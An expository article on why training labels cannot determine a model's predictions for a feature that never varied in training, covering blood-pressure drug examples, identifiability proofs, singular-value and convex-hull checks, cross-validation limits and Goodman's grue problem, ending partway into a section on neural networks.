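# Extrapolating to an unseen feature: why existing labels cannot settle its effect, and what held-out labels can test

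## What an unseen feature is and how to recognise one

A machine learning model is a rule that predicts an answer from a set of measurements. *Training* fits this rule to examples whose correct answers are already known. Each measured property of an example is a *feature*, or input dimension, and the example's correct answer is its *label*. An *unseen feature* is one that had the same value in every training example or was left out of the training records. It causes trouble when it takes a new value in later cases. The model still returns a prediction, usually without any sign of a problem, but that prediction is based on something other than the labels.

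Pfister and Bühlmann (2024), in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, mention the example of applying the results of an adult drug trial to infants. The trial alone cannot justify this step because nobody fully understands the mechanism, so it also requires knowledge from outside the trial.

### Two drugs and three relations

Suppose a hospital wants to predict how far a drug lowers a patient's blood pressure. The feature x1 is the dose, with 1 for a standard dose, and the label is the fall in pressure in millimetres of mercury (mmHg). The training patients took anything from no drug to a double dose. Assume for now that the readings have no noise, and that the fall is 10 mmHg at the standard dose and 20 mmHg at the double dose, with a straight line in between. Another column, x2, records the dose of a second drug and is all zeros because no one in the study took that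 drug. A new patient then takes a standard dose of both drugs.

Here are three relations the hospital might believe in:

- A: fall = 10·x1
- B: fall = 10·x1 + 15·x2
- C: fall = 10·x1·(1 − x2)

Under A the second drug does nothing. Under B it lowers the pressure by 15 mmHg, whatever else the patient takes. Under C it blocks the first drug, and a full dose blocks it completely. C contains an *interaction*, meaning the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. Every training patient has x2 = 0, which reduces all three relations to 10·x1, so all three fit every training patient perfectly.

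| Patient | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 = 1, x2 = 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| x1 = 2, x2 = 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| x1 = 0, x2 = 1 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| x1 = 1, x2 = 1 | 10 | 25 | 0 |

Common painkillers behave a little like C. *Indomethacin-Induced Hypertensive Crisis* describes a woman whose blood pressure rose dangerously soon after she took indomethacin, and notes that painkillers of this family (NSAIDs, which include naproxen) weaken several kinds of blood-pressure drug. A 2017 review, *Cardiovascular Risk of Nonsteroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs*, cites a pooled analysis in which NSAIDs raised mean blood pressure by about 5 mmHg, with a statistically significant rise only among patients already taking medication for high blood pressure. An interaction would produce this pattern, but a significant result in one subgroup and not in others is weak evidence that the effects differ.

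The *support* of the training data is the set of inputs that the training distribution can produce. In the hospital's case it is every pair with x1 between 0 and 2 and x2 equal to 0. *Extrapolation* is prediction for an input outside the support. Pfister and Bühlmann define it the same way and point out that, without added assumptions, the data do not identify the relation there. The answer for a case is not identified, or *underdetermined*, when two or more relations fit the data equally well but disagree on that case. It is *partially identified* when an assumption narrows it without fixing it. For example, if pharmacologists knew that the second drug never reduces the fall, that would rule out C, and the answer for the new patient would be at least 10. If a learning program returns A when given the hospital's table, the labels did not determine that choice. The program's *inductive bias*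 is whatever led it to return A rather than B or C.

Analysts usually guard against a bad model with *held-out labelled data*, which they keep out of training and use only to check predictions. Suppose the hospital sets aside a fifth of its study patients for this. A, B and C all get a perfect score, because x2 is 0 for those patients too. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) make the general point in *Diversify and Disambiguate*. They consider all the functions whose error on the training distribution is below some small threshold. Any two of these functions make nearly identical predictions on that distribution, so a validation set from the same source gives no reason to prefer one to another. A single noise-free reading from a patient on both drugs would distinguish A, B and C, which thousands more study patients could not do.

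### Five situations under one name

Researchers usually call all of this "out-of-distribution", a broad term. A survey, *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), applies it whenever the joint distribution of inputs and labels differs between training and test. By that definition, a second hospital with the same kinds of patients but more of them on double doses is out of distribution, even though each of its patients resembles someone in the training table. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the term alone does not specify what changed. The survey separates "covariate shift", where only the inputs shift and the relation between input and label stays the same, from cases where the relation itself shifts. The patient on two drugs is a case of covariate shift, since human physiology has not changed. But the unchanged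 relation is of little help, because the training labels covered only the part of it where x2 is 0.

A more useful sorting asks what the training inputs looked like. At least five situations deserve separate treatment.

The mildest case is probably a value beyond the observed range of a feature, such as when the study stopped at double the standard dose and the new patient takes five times the standard. The labels show how the fall depends on x1 up to the edge of that range, but not whether the line continues, flattens or turns beyond it. Even this mild case can make predictions worse. *Calibrating Scientific Foundation Models with Inference-Time Stochastic Attention* (2026) describes an experiment that held out roughly the top tenth of one feature at a time, over 61 features in eight datasets, and retrained every method without those rows. On all eight datasets, every method that relied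 on a single model scored worse than it had on ordinary random splits.

A combination of values can be new even if each value occurred before. Suppose some patients took only the first drug, others took only the second, and nobody took both. If patients on the second drug alone have no fall in pressure, that rules out B (third row of the table above). A and C still fit the data, but they disagree by 10 mmHg about a patient who takes both drugs. A learner can do well here if the parts combine in a simple way, which for drugs would mean that their effects add up. In C they don't. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) studies models trained on the output of several simulated experts and tests them on questions that require chaining two facts when no single expert knew both. A model may get such questions right if it leans toward simple solutions and chaining is simpler than memorising every pair.

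The hospital's original problem was a feature that had been constant in training. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) gives a similar example with images. A neural network learns to tell cats from dogs using training images whose top-left pixel is always red, and is then given an image where that pixel is yellow. The training images fit the rule "cat or dog" and the rule "cat or dog, with the answers swapped if the pixel is yellow" equally well, even though nobody expects a practical system to fail over one pixel. More formally, if the true label is x1 and x2 = 0 throughout training, then x1 XOR x2 (which is 1 when exactly one of the two is 1) also fits every training example. If x2 = 1 throughout testing, that rule is wrong on every test example. The standard sample-size guarantees of learning theory don't apply here, because they assume that training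 and test inputs come from the same distribution.

A feature can also have varied in training without anyone recording it. Suppose a fifth of the study patients were taking a full dose of the second drug, regardless of their dose of the first, and the table has no x2 column. If B is true, the average fall at dose x1 is 10·x1 + 3. If C is true, it is 8·x1. A model trained on x1 alone learns that average, which is correct for that population. Guo, Wildberger and Schölkopf (2023), in *Out-of-Variable Generalization for Discriminative Models*, treat this as a separate problem and give the example of two laboratories. Lab A has lifestyle factors, blood tests and diagnoses. Lab B has blood tests and genomic data but no diagnoses, and would like to use Lab A's model. They stress that the problem can occur even when the underlying distribution is the same and only the recorded columns differ. This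 case is more hopeful than that of a constant feature, because the second drug affected some of the training labels, so their scatter contains some information about its effect.

Lastly, two features may always have moved together. Suppose every study patient took a combination tablet, so that x1 = x2 on every line. Both columns vary over their full range, so neither looks odd. But 10·x1, 10·x2 and 5·x1 + 5·x2 all fit the data, and for a patient on the first drug alone they predict 10, 0 and 5. *Towards a Theoretical Framework of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ye, Xie and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with coloured digits. In training, every image labelled 0 has a red background and every image labelled 1 has a blue one; elsewhere the colours are reversed. The training images alone don't show whether the task is to distinguish the digits or the colours, and a classifier that learned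 the colours will get every reversed image wrong. Lee and colleagues describe a dataset of cows on grass and camels on sand. The label of one photograph of a cow in a desert would decide between an animal classifier and a background classifier. They also cite a chest X-ray dataset in which many patients with a collapsed lung already had a drain in place to treat it. A classifier can learn to detect the drain, and then it does worse on untreated patients, for whom a diagnosis would matter most.

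### Checks to run, in order

The first check is for constant columns, because it only requires counting the distinct values in each column of the training table. Recording each column's smallest and largest values at the same time also helps catch inputs outside the observed range. A category that never appears in the table is a constant column too. If the table records five hospital wards and a new patient is in a sixth, the yes-or-no column "is in ward six" would be "no" in every row of the table.

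Much software silently removes constant columns. In Python, scikit-learn's *sklearn.feature_selection.VarianceThreshold* by default removes every feature that has the same value in all samples. This is reasonable data cleaning, because a constant column cannot improve the fit, but the resulting model has no input for x2 and so predicts a fall of 10 for the patient on both drugs. The hospital has then adopted relation A without anyone choosing it. The remedy is to keep a list of the dropped columns and their constant values, and to compare every new input against it.

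Detecting the combination tablet takes linear algebra, because counting distinct values will not expose it. The training inputs form a matrix X with one row per patient and one column per feature, plus a column of ones for the baseline. A linear model has one coefficient per column, and multiplying X by the list of coefficients gives the prediction for every training patient. If some nonzero list v gives Xv = 0, adding any multiple of v to the coefficients leaves every training prediction unchanged but can change the predictions for new patients by any amount. The *singular values* of X show whether such a v exists. Each singular value belongs to a direction v of length one and equals the length of Xv, so a zero marks a direction in which the coefficients can change without affecting the training predictions. When x2 is always 0, that direction changes only the coefficient of x2. For the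 combination tablet, it raises the coefficient of x1 and lowers that of x2 by the same amount.

In *Estimability Tools for Package Developers*, Lenth (2015) creates nine observations of four features, none of them constant, where x3 = 3·x1 − 2·x2 and x4 = x2 − x1 + 4. He fits the same linear model twice, entering the features in a different order each time. The coefficients are quite different, but both fits match the data equally well. The two fits give the same predictions for three of six new rows. For the other three, one fit predicts 23, 5 and 8, while the other predicts 47, −19 and 14.

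You can find the bad rows without fitting twice. The prediction for a new row is unique exactly when that row is a linear combination of training rows, or equivalently when it is at right angles to every free direction v. Computers round numbers, so the test needs a tolerance. Lenth flags a row if the squared length of its part along the free directions is at least 10⁻⁸ of the row's squared length. The statistical language R has since added a similar test to its prediction function for linear models. According to R Documentation's *Predict method for Linear Model Fits*, the function now warns by default when a new row lies outside the subspace of the training data. Another option, "often recommended in new code", returns a missing value for such rows.

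This check only covers the columns somebody put into the matrix. In the example where patients took one drug or the other but never both, the columns for the baseline, x1 and x2 pass, and so does the new patient on both drugs. But expressing relation C requires a column for the product x1·x2. That column is zero for every existing patient, so the new patient fails once it is added. The check also takes the model's form for granted outside the observed range. A patient on five times the standard dose passes because a straight line has a unique value there, even though the relation may not be straight at that dose.

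Singular values depend on units, so a dose in grams looks a thousand times less variable than the same dose in milligrams. It is better to divide each column by a difference that matters in practice, such as one full dose, and then look for singular values close to zero compared with the rest. Dividing by the column's standard deviation in training is more common, but it is wrong for this purpose because it makes a column with a single 1 among ten thousand rows look as variable as any other.

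The remaining check is to compare the column lists for features that the new inputs have but the training table lacks. No calculation on the training matrix can find these features, because they are not in it. The lists also do not show whether such a feature was constant in training or varied without being recorded. To find out, somebody has to ask the people who ran the study whether any of their patients took the second drug. If a feature is missing from both tables, none of the checks described here will find it, and the only way to catch it is to know how the new cases differ from the old ones.

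### Why the convex hull is a poor test

Another popular check uses the convex hull of the training inputs, which is the smallest convex shape that contains them. For one feature, the hull is the interval from the lowest value to the highest. For two, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. Many writers call a prediction interpolation if the new input falls in the hull and extrapolation if it does not. This works tolerably with two features. The hull of the hospital's data is a line segment at x2 = 0, and the patient on both drugs is clearly off it.

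With many features, though, nearly every new point lies outside the hull. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) start from a theorem about points spread uniformly in a ball of d dimensions. As d grows, the chance that a new point lies in the hull of N earlier ones goes to 1 if N exceeds 2^(d/2)/d, and to 0 if N is below it. For 100 dimensions, that threshold is around 11 trillion points. They found a similar drop in real images. They passed the test images of MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR and ImageNet (both photographs) through an image-recognition network already trained on ImageNet, and kept only some of the 512 numbers by which the network represents each image. With 10 numbers per image, between 90% and 95% of the test images lay in the hull of the training images. With 30, the share was 14% for MNIST, 0% for CIFAR and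 1% for ImageNet.

These were ordinary test images from the same source as the training images, the kind on which networks do well. So a hull test in high dimensions flags nearly every input and cannot single out the few where an unseen feature has changed. This problem remains even if photographs vary along only a few underlying factors, because the test depends on the dimension of the smallest flat subspace that contains the data. Balestriero and colleagues found the same problem in an extreme case, with points along a single curve that winds through many dimensions. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) notes that if there are more features than examples, a new point will almost never be in the hull, which makes computing the hull useless.

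Reducing the number of dimensions first brings more test points inside the hull. In *Calibrating Scientific Foundation Models with Inference-Time Stochastic Attention*, between 46.0% and 99.6% of test points were in the hull after projection onto the directions that hold 99% of the training variance. On one dataset whose inputs are nearly two-dimensional, only 1.3% were in the hull when it used all 14 features. Whether a point is inside the hull therefore depends on the coordinates, and for an unseen feature this projection is the wrong choice. A column that never varied in training holds none of the training variance, so the projection discards it and places the patient on both drugs among the patients on one.

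The hull can also be misleading with only two features. Suppose the training patients took no drug, a double dose of the first, or a double dose of the second. The point x1 = x2 = 1 is halfway between the two treated groups, so it is in the hull and counts as interpolation. But no patient took both drugs, so an interaction between them could be of any size. The hull is only a rough stand-in for the support, which is what matters.

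### Almost constant is nearly as bad

If even one training patient took the second drug, x2 is no longer constant, it has two distinct values, and every singular value is above zero. The computer will then return a unique estimate of the drug's effect, but that estimate may be poor.

Real readings scatter, so let σ be the standard deviation of individual readings around the true relation, and suppose that x2 has one fixed effect and is unrelated to x1. The standard error of the estimated effect, which is the typical size of its error, is then

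standard error = σ / (√n · sd(x2))

where n is the number of patients and sd(x2) the standard deviation of the second drug's dose. Take σ = 10 mmHg and 10,000 patients, one of whom took a full dose. Then sd(x2) is about 0.01 and √n is 100, their product is 1, and the standard error is about 10 mmHg. That is no better than a single patient's reading, which makes sense, because a single patient's reading is all there is. The other 9,999 patients pin down what the first drug does and contribute nothing on the second.

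If k patients out of many took the full dose, the error is roughly σ/√k and the total hardly matters. With one such patient in a million the error is 10, and with 100 it is 1. If the one patient took a standard dose of both drugs and had a fall of 12 mmHg, subtracting the 10 that the first drug accounts for gives an estimated effect of 2 for the second, with a 95% interval from about −18 to +22. That interval includes A (no effect), B (+15) and C (−10 at this dose), so one patient's result cannot rule out any of them. Even a precise estimate would hold only for the doses that the patient took, unless one assumes that there is no interaction.

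The same problem arises when features almost always move together. If x1 and x2 have correlation r, the standard error grows by a further factor of 1/√(1 − r²), which is about 7 at r = 0.99 and increases without bound as r approaches 1.

A similar result in learning theory does not assume linearity. Aaronson and colleagues divide how often an event occurs in training by how often it occurs in use, and take the smallest such ratio over all events that are reasonably common in use. The number of training examples their guarantee requires is inversely proportional to this ratio, apart from a logarithmic factor. If a new clinic gives everybody the second drug and one training patient in 10,000 took it, the ratio is at most 1/10,000, and the guarantee requires at least 10,000 times as many examples as it would without the shift. If no training patient took the drug, the ratio is zero and the guarantee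 no longer applies.

Nitrate use was an almost constant feature in trials of sildenafil, the drug sold as Viagra, because very few of the men took nitrates. Sildenafil strengthens the pressure-lowering effect of nitrates, which people take for heart disease, and doctors must not prescribe the two together. *Safety of sildenafil citrate* pools 67 placebo-controlled trials, in which 16 of the 8,691 men on sildenafil were also taking nitrates. None of the 16 reported low blood pressure as a side effect, but this result is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true risk as high as 17%. A man's own report of a side effect is also a much coarser label than a pressure reading. Although the trials were large and well run, only those 16 men provided evidence about taking the two drugs together. The clear evidence came from interaction studies, in which researchers gave men both drugs on purpose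 and found consistent falls in blood pressure.

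## Why the labels already collected cannot settle the question

The sildenafil trials had only 16 men on both drugs. The hospital in the blood-pressure example has no patients on both, so its labels cannot show which effect the combination has. A few lines of algebra prove this for every learning method and for any number of further patients like those already in the table.

### Changing the relation without changing the fit

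Let f be any relation that fits the training labels, and let g be any function of the features. Combine them into a new relation:

h(x) = f(x) + x2·g(x)

1. Every training patient has x2 = 0. The added term is therefore zero for all of them, and h gives each the same prediction as f.
2. Now take a new patient x* whose x2 has some value c other than zero, and pick any number v. Let g be the constant (v − f(x*))/c. The prediction for the new patient is then f(x*) + c·(v − f(x*))/c, which is v.
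3. Nothing restricted the choice of v. So for every number, some relation predicts that number for the new patient and fits the training labels exactly as well as f does.

If f is relation A, then g = 15 gives relation B and g = −10·x1 gives relation C. Setting g = 990 gives a fall of 1,000 mmHg for the patient on both drugs. We know from physiology that this is physically impossible, but the hospital's table doesn't rule it out.

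The formula also covers every possibility. If some relation h agrees with f whenever x2 = 0, then dividing h − f by x2 gives the g that turns one into the other. So g is exactly what the hospital does not know. (If the constant value had been 3 and not 0, the added term would be (x2 − 3)·g(x).)

Noise in the readings doesn't help distinguish f from h, because squared error, accuracy and likelihood all depend only on the predictions and the labels, and f and h make the same predictions for every training patient. Requiring a smooth relation doesn't help either, since h is smooth whenever f and g are. A learner may still prefer f or h, for instance because its coefficients are smaller, but that preference is an inductive bias.

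The labels can help indirectly. If pharmacologists knew that the two drugs were nearly the same molecule, the first drug's measured effect would be a good guide to the second's effect, but that knowledge would have to come from outside the table.

### An error that no method can avoid

The hospital's table would be the same whether relation B or relation C were true, because B and C agree on every patient in it. Whatever method the hospital uses would therefore make the same prediction in both cases. The correct answer for the patient on both drugs is 25 mmHg if B is true and 0 if C is true. The prediction's errors in the two cases add up to at least 25 mmHg, so at least one of them must be 12.5 mmHg or more.

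The general version is just as short. Suppose two relations produce identical data and give answers a and b for the new case, which differ by D. Then

|p − a| + |p − b| ≥ |a − b| = D

so the error is at least D/2 in one of the two worlds. If the readings are noisy, "identical data" means that both worlds produce every possible table with the same probability. The prediction then varies from table to table, but the average errors still add up to at least D. The number of patients appears nowhere in the argument, so the bound is the same for ten patients and for ten million.

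This limits what a method can guarantee, but a method may do much better in practice. A hospital that always predicts 25 is exactly right in B's world. If it has good reasons to think B is far more likely than C, it should predict something near 25. Those reasons cannot come from the table, because the table does not change the odds between B and C. The perturbation proof also shows that D can be arbitrarily large, so without a further assumption the error has no finite limit.

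The bound applies only if the two worlds produce identical data, which is worth checking. When a fifth of the study patients took the second drug without anyone recording it, B and C predicted different average falls at every dose, so data from enough patients would distinguish them.

McCormick (2026), in *Position*, proves a version of this for questions with distinct answers, such as whether the second drug strengthens the first or blocks it. If two explanations produce the same data but imply different answers, any rule for answering is wrong with probability at least 1/2 under one of them. This is because the probabilities of giving the two answers cannot add up to more than 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or less. A corollary extends this to datasets of every size, and McCormick uses it to reply to people who expect to find the true explanation eventually by collecting more data. On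 this view, more data help only if they come from new settings, experiments or measurements.

McCormick illustrates the point with a simulation of Gregor Mendel's experiments on peas. Mendel crossed a line of plants that had round, yellow peas with a line that had wrinkled, green peas, and all the offspring had round, yellow peas. Crossing those offspring with each other gave four types in the ratio 9:3:3:1, with round-yellow the most common. Both Mendel's theory of inheritance and a rival theory that McCormick built predict this ratio. In the rival theory, two separate weighted coin flips determine the shape and colour of a plant's peas, whatever its parents were. Each flip gives the dominant trait with probability 3/4, so round-yellow has probability 9/16.

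The parents' appearance is an unseen feature because both parents were round and yellow in every one of these crosses. If one of these round-yellow plants is crossed with a wrinkled-green one, each of the four types has probability 1/4 under Mendel's theory, while round-yellow still has probability 9/16 under the coin-flip theory. The two probabilities for round-yellow differ by 5/16, so any estimate of its share that uses only the original counts is off by at least 5/32, or about 16 percentage points, under one of the two theories. McCormick simulated 6,000 offspring, and simulating six million from the same crosses would not change this.

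McCormick also trained 60 small neural networks on the original crosses, varying only the random seed. Those that scored best on held-out data gave round-yellow a probability of nearly one half for the new cross, when the correct figure was a quarter. After training on data that included the new kind of cross, labelled as such, the average was 26%. McCormick stresses how much the networks' predictions varied without those data, but the variation was several times smaller than the error they shared. Anyone who took their rough agreement as a sign of accuracy would have been badly misled.

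### Data on a thin set

The term x2·g(x) works for a constant column but not for the combination tablet, where both doses varied while staying equal. McCormick has a more general result that covers the tablet. Suppose the training inputs lie on a smooth surface with fewer dimensions than the space around it, like a line in a plane. Then for any relation f and any region the surface does not touch, there is another relation that agrees with f everywhere on the surface but differs from it somewhere in that region.

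The proof uses a bump function, which is positive inside a small ball, zero outside it and smooth everywhere. In the tablet example, the training doses lie on the line x1 = x2. A patient on a standard dose of the first drug alone is at the point (1, 0), about 0.71 away from that line. Let r be the distance from this patient divided by 0.5, and define

bump = exp(1 − 1/(1 − r²)) if r < 1, and 0 otherwise

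The bump equals 1 at the patient and falls to 0 at a distance of 0.5, before it reaches the line. Adding 15 times the bump to f raises the prediction for this patient by 15 mmHg without changing the prediction for anyone who took the tablet.

The proof holds in any number of dimensions. It requires only a gap between the new input and the training inputs, so it applies equally to a patient on five times the standard dose. The number of dimensions affects how much of the input space the training data leave uncovered. If the training data fill a square, the inputs inside it are covered, but if they lie on a line in the plane, almost every point of the plane is uncovered.

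The result assumes that the candidate relations include some with bumps. McCormick notes that this holds for rich families of functions, and that large neural networks can approximate such bumps. The assumption fails when the candidates are all straight lines, which is why the singular-value check gave a unique prediction at five times the dose. Ruling out bumps is therefore one way to get an answer, but it requires an assumption about the very inputs that have no labels.

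Even a restriction as strong as "the relation is linear" may not be enough. In *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021) study classification with a straight boundary between two classes. The boundary depends on the relevant features and is the same in every environment, meaning every setting that supplies data. Suppose these features stay within a bounded range in training and leave a gap on either side of the boundary. A slightly tilted boundary then fits in the same gap and separates the training examples equally well, but it classifies some points further out differently. Ahuja and colleagues prove that for every deterministic algorithm there is then some new environment where its error exceeds the unavoidable noise.

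This differs from linear regression, where an earlier theorem guarantees good predictions outside the training range if the training environments are numerous and varied enough. The difference probably arises because a numerical label helps to fix a slope, while a class label only shows which side of the boundary an example is on. Even in regression, the training labels don't determine the coefficient of a feature that was zero in every training environment.

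### Why cross-validation cannot choose

Analysts usually choose between candidate models by cross-validation. They split the labelled examples into, say, five parts, fit each candidate on four, score it on the fifth, repeat this until each part has been used once for scoring, and pick the candidate with the lowest average error. Relations A, B and C tie on every part, just as they tied on the fifth of the patients that the hospital held out, so cross-validation cannot choose between them.

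A theorem in Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, shows that none can. Suppose there are two candidate relations and one of them generated the labels. Let ε be the typical difference between their predictions over the training distribution (the square root of the average squared difference). There are n labels, each with independent, normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ. A "test" is any procedure, random or not, that takes the n labelled examples and names one of the candidates. In whichever of the two worlds the test does worse,

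probability of naming the right relation ≤ Φ(√n·ε / 2σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Φ(0) is 1/2, and Φ(3) is already 0.999.

The proof has three steps:

1. The worse of the two success rates cannot exceed their average, so it is enough to bound the average.
2. Fix the inputs, and let S be the square root of the summed squared differences between the two relations' predictions for them. Telling the relations apart is now a matter of deciding which of two normal distributions produced the labels. The best possible test compares how probable the labels are under each relation, and its average success rate is exactly Φ(S/2σ).
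3. The inputs are themselves random, and S² averages at most n·ε². Because Φ(S/2σ) is a concave function of S², averaging over the inputs cannot push the success rate above the bound.

If the feature was exactly constant in training, the two candidates agree on every possible training input, so ε = 0. The bound is then Φ(0) = 1/2 for every n and every σ, which a coin toss achieves.

The theorem covers any procedure that chooses a candidate using only the n labelled examples. Cross-validation is one such procedure. A random hold-out split is another, since it just divides the same data once and the held-out labels count towards n. The theorem also covers choosing the candidate with the lowest training error and tuning a model's settings on a validation set. A procedure falls outside the theorem only if it uses other information, such as labels from patients with x2 ≠ 0.

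The bound rises above 50% when the feature is nearly, but not exactly, constant. In the earlier case of one full dose among 10,000 patients, with σ = 10, suppose the hospital must choose between relations A and B. They differ by 15 for that one patient and are equal for the rest, so ε = 15/√10,000 = 0.15 and the bound is Φ(0.75), or about 77%. With a million patients, about a hundred of whom took the second drug, the bound is Φ(7.5), which is practically 100%.

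Aguilar and colleagues also ran experiments, but these do not directly demonstrate the theorem. One uses the sine curve and a ninth-degree polynomial that approximates it. The two typically differ by 0.0016 between −π and π, and by about 230 between π and 3π. In 300 trials with data from the sine curve, cross-validation chose correctly among four sets of input features 244 times and chose polynomials of degree seven or nine the other 56 times. It did far better than chance because the candidates differ slightly inside the training range and the noise is low enough for that difference to show. For the same reason, as Aguilar and colleagues acknowledge, the theorem puts no useful limit on success here. With an exactly constant feature, there is no such difference to detect.

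They also gave a network periodic input features whose frequency was 10% too low. Inside the training range, its average error was 0.004, compared with 0.008 for a network with the correct frequency. Outside the range, its error rose to 0.258, while the other network's was 0.008. An analyst who compared the two networks on held-out data from the training range would have picked the one with the wrong frequency.

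### Goodman's emeralds

Nelson Goodman described this problem in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), using an invented word, "grue". Given some future time t, a thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before t, or if it is blue and no one examines it before t. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. The observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but for an emerald first examined after t, the first rule predicts green and the second predicts blue.

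In the hospital's notation, x2 is 0 for an emerald examined before t and 1 for any other, so it is 0 in every observation made so far. The grue rule works just like the rule of Aaronson and colleagues in which "cat" and "dog" swap when one pixel turns yellow. The hospital could in principle give a volunteer both drugs tomorrow, but nobody can examine an emerald after t until t arrives.

Goodman's puzzle builds on an older one from David Hume. Roberts (2014), in *Again With the Grue!*, describes it as the question of what good reason we have to expect observed patterns to continue. Logic alone cannot give us one, because a pattern can stop without contradiction. Appealing to experience is circular, because it assumes that what held in the past will hold in the future.

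Goodman's puzzle remains even for someone untroubled by Hume's. Suppose the hospital is certain that nature is regular and that drugs will act tomorrow as they do today. A, B and C are all regular relations, and each could have held since the beginning of time. The hospital cannot choose between them by expecting the pattern to continue, because the table fits several patterns that continue differently.

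Speaks (2006), in *Goodman's new riddle of induction*, reports that Goodman thought Hume's problem had no answer and needed none. Goodman wanted to justify inductions as we justify deductions, by showing that they follow the rules. We then have to adjust the rules and the inferences we accept until they fit each other. Philosophers later named this technique "reflective equilibrium", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* lists it among his important contributions. The difficulty is finding a rule that allows "green" and excludes "grue".

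The definition of "grue" mentions a time, but Goodman argued that this makes it more complicated than "green" only for someone who starts with the words "green" and "blue". He introduced a second word, "bleen", for things that are blue if examined before t and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue if examined before t and bleen otherwise, so "green" would be the more complicated word for them.

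The same thing can happen with the hospital's table. Suppose a clerk records an "adjusted fall", equal to the fall in pressure minus 15·x2, instead of the fall itself. Since x2 is always 0, the two columns contain the same numbers. A is the simple relation (10·x1) for the plain fall, where B needs an extra term, but B is the simple relation (10·x1) for the adjusted fall, where A needs the extra term −15·x2. A learner that looks for the simplest relation will therefore choose A or B depending on which quantity the same numbers are taken to measure.

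Nobody would record the adjusted fall without a reason, which is a fair point in favour of A, but it rests on knowledge of drugs and of how people measure things, not on the labels. McCormick recommends that anyone who picks an explanation for its simplicity state what counts as simple and which other explanations remain compatible with the data. Goodman also looked beyond the emeralds for his own solution. He called "green" better entrenched because people have long used it in successful predictions and have never used "grue".

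### Does the argument prove too much?

One could object that this argument must be wrong because it would also rule out machine learning, which plainly works. A relation can have a bump anywhere, including between two training patients. If one patient took a dose of 1.0 and the next a dose of 1.1, some relation fits both and is wildly wrong at 1.05. By the same reasoning, no labels could ever support any prediction about a new input.

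Part of the objection is correct. More than one rule always fits a finite table, even inside the support, and every learner needs an inductive bias to choose between them. The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published in the 1990s, make this precise. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, explain them with bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds. Suppose you know whether six of the kinds are tasty. That leaves four ways to label the other two. Whatever an algorithm predicts for those two, it gets both right under one labelling, one right under two, and neither right under the fourth. Averaged over the four, every algorithm is right half of the time. Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent.

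Sterkenburg and Grünwald reject that conclusion. The average treats all labellings as equally likely, which is the same as assuming that a separate fair coin decides whether each kind of bowl is tasty. Six labels then carry no information about a seventh, so using this average assumes that learning is impossible. The weaker claim that no algorithm works well in every possible situation still holds.

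Sterkenburg and Grünwald add that many standard methods need both data and a *model*, here meaning the set of relations that the analyst is willing to consider. Learning theory can then show that a method does well relative to that set. This is enough to justify choosing the relation with the smallest training error over the one with the largest. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) states that there is no "absolute" justification for any choice of model. Sterkenburg and Grünwald also see no need for a general principle that the world is suited to induction, since analysts can make and defend assumptions specific to each application.

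All prediction rests on assumptions, but an unseen feature is a special case because of what happens when an assumption is wrong. Suppose the hospital uses a relation that is right except for doses between 1.0 and 1.1, and that one study patient in 100 takes such a dose. The chance that 1,000 further patients include no one in that range is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. The new data will therefore almost certainly include such patients, and with enough of them the hospital can detect and correct the error despite the noise. An error over a narrower range of doses could go unnoticed for longer, but it would affect fewer patients. So for people like those in the study, the average harm from undetected errors of a given size shrinks as the data grow.

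Now suppose the hospital has settled on A and the truth is B. The probability that none of the next 1,000 study patients takes the second drug is exactly 1, and it is still 1 for a million patients. The study therefore never reveals the mistake, which affects every patient who takes both drugs. More of the same data can correct a wrong guess inside the support, but not one about the effect of an unseen feature.

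Aguilar and colleagues distinguish their problem from the no-free-lunch problem by what would solve each. Assuming that the relation is smooth or simple solves the no-free-lunch problem, because labels then carry information about nearby inputs. It does not solve theirs, because the sine curve and its polynomial are both smooth and simple. Labels from beyond the training range would separate their two candidates, but the no-free-lunch result would still hold for every input that remains unlabelled. The paper adds that smoothness assumptions fail to help only if they leave both candidates possible. If the hospital knew, for example, that the second drug could change the fall by at most 5 mmHg, it could rule out both B and C for the patient on both drugs.

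Predicting the fall for the patient on both drugs also requires more of a model than predicting it for patients like those in the study. Suppose the hospital assumes that fall = a·x1 + b·x2, and that B is true. The model then includes the true relation, with a = 10 and b = 15. This is enough for patients like those in the study, because the labels determine a, but not for the patient on both drugs, because the labels fit every value of b. For that patient, the model would also have to exclude every relation that matches the true one at x2 = 0 but predicts a different fall for the patient.

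Very few labels are enough when a model meets both conditions. Aguilar and colleagues consider the family a·sin x + b·cos x. If the true curve belongs to this family, two noise-free readings at randomly chosen points determine a and b with probability 1, and therefore the whole curve, even far from the readings. In the hospital example, b is a different coefficient, and even ten million noise-free readings from the study population would not determine it.

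## What learners do with a feature they have never seen vary

The labels are consistent with any fall for the patient on both drugs, but the hospital's software still prints a single number. That number depends on how the learning method handles a quantity the data don't determine. Common methods handle it so differently that they can give quite different predictions from the same table.

### A weight that training never changes

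A small neural network for the hospital's table passes the two doses through a number of units called neurons. Neuron j computes

z_j = w_j1·x1 + w_j2·x2 + b_j

where training adjusts the weights w and the baseline b. The network applies a fixed function φ to each z_j and adds up the results with further weights u_j, so its prediction is N = Σ u_j·φ(z_j). A common choice of φ is ReLU, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with 0.

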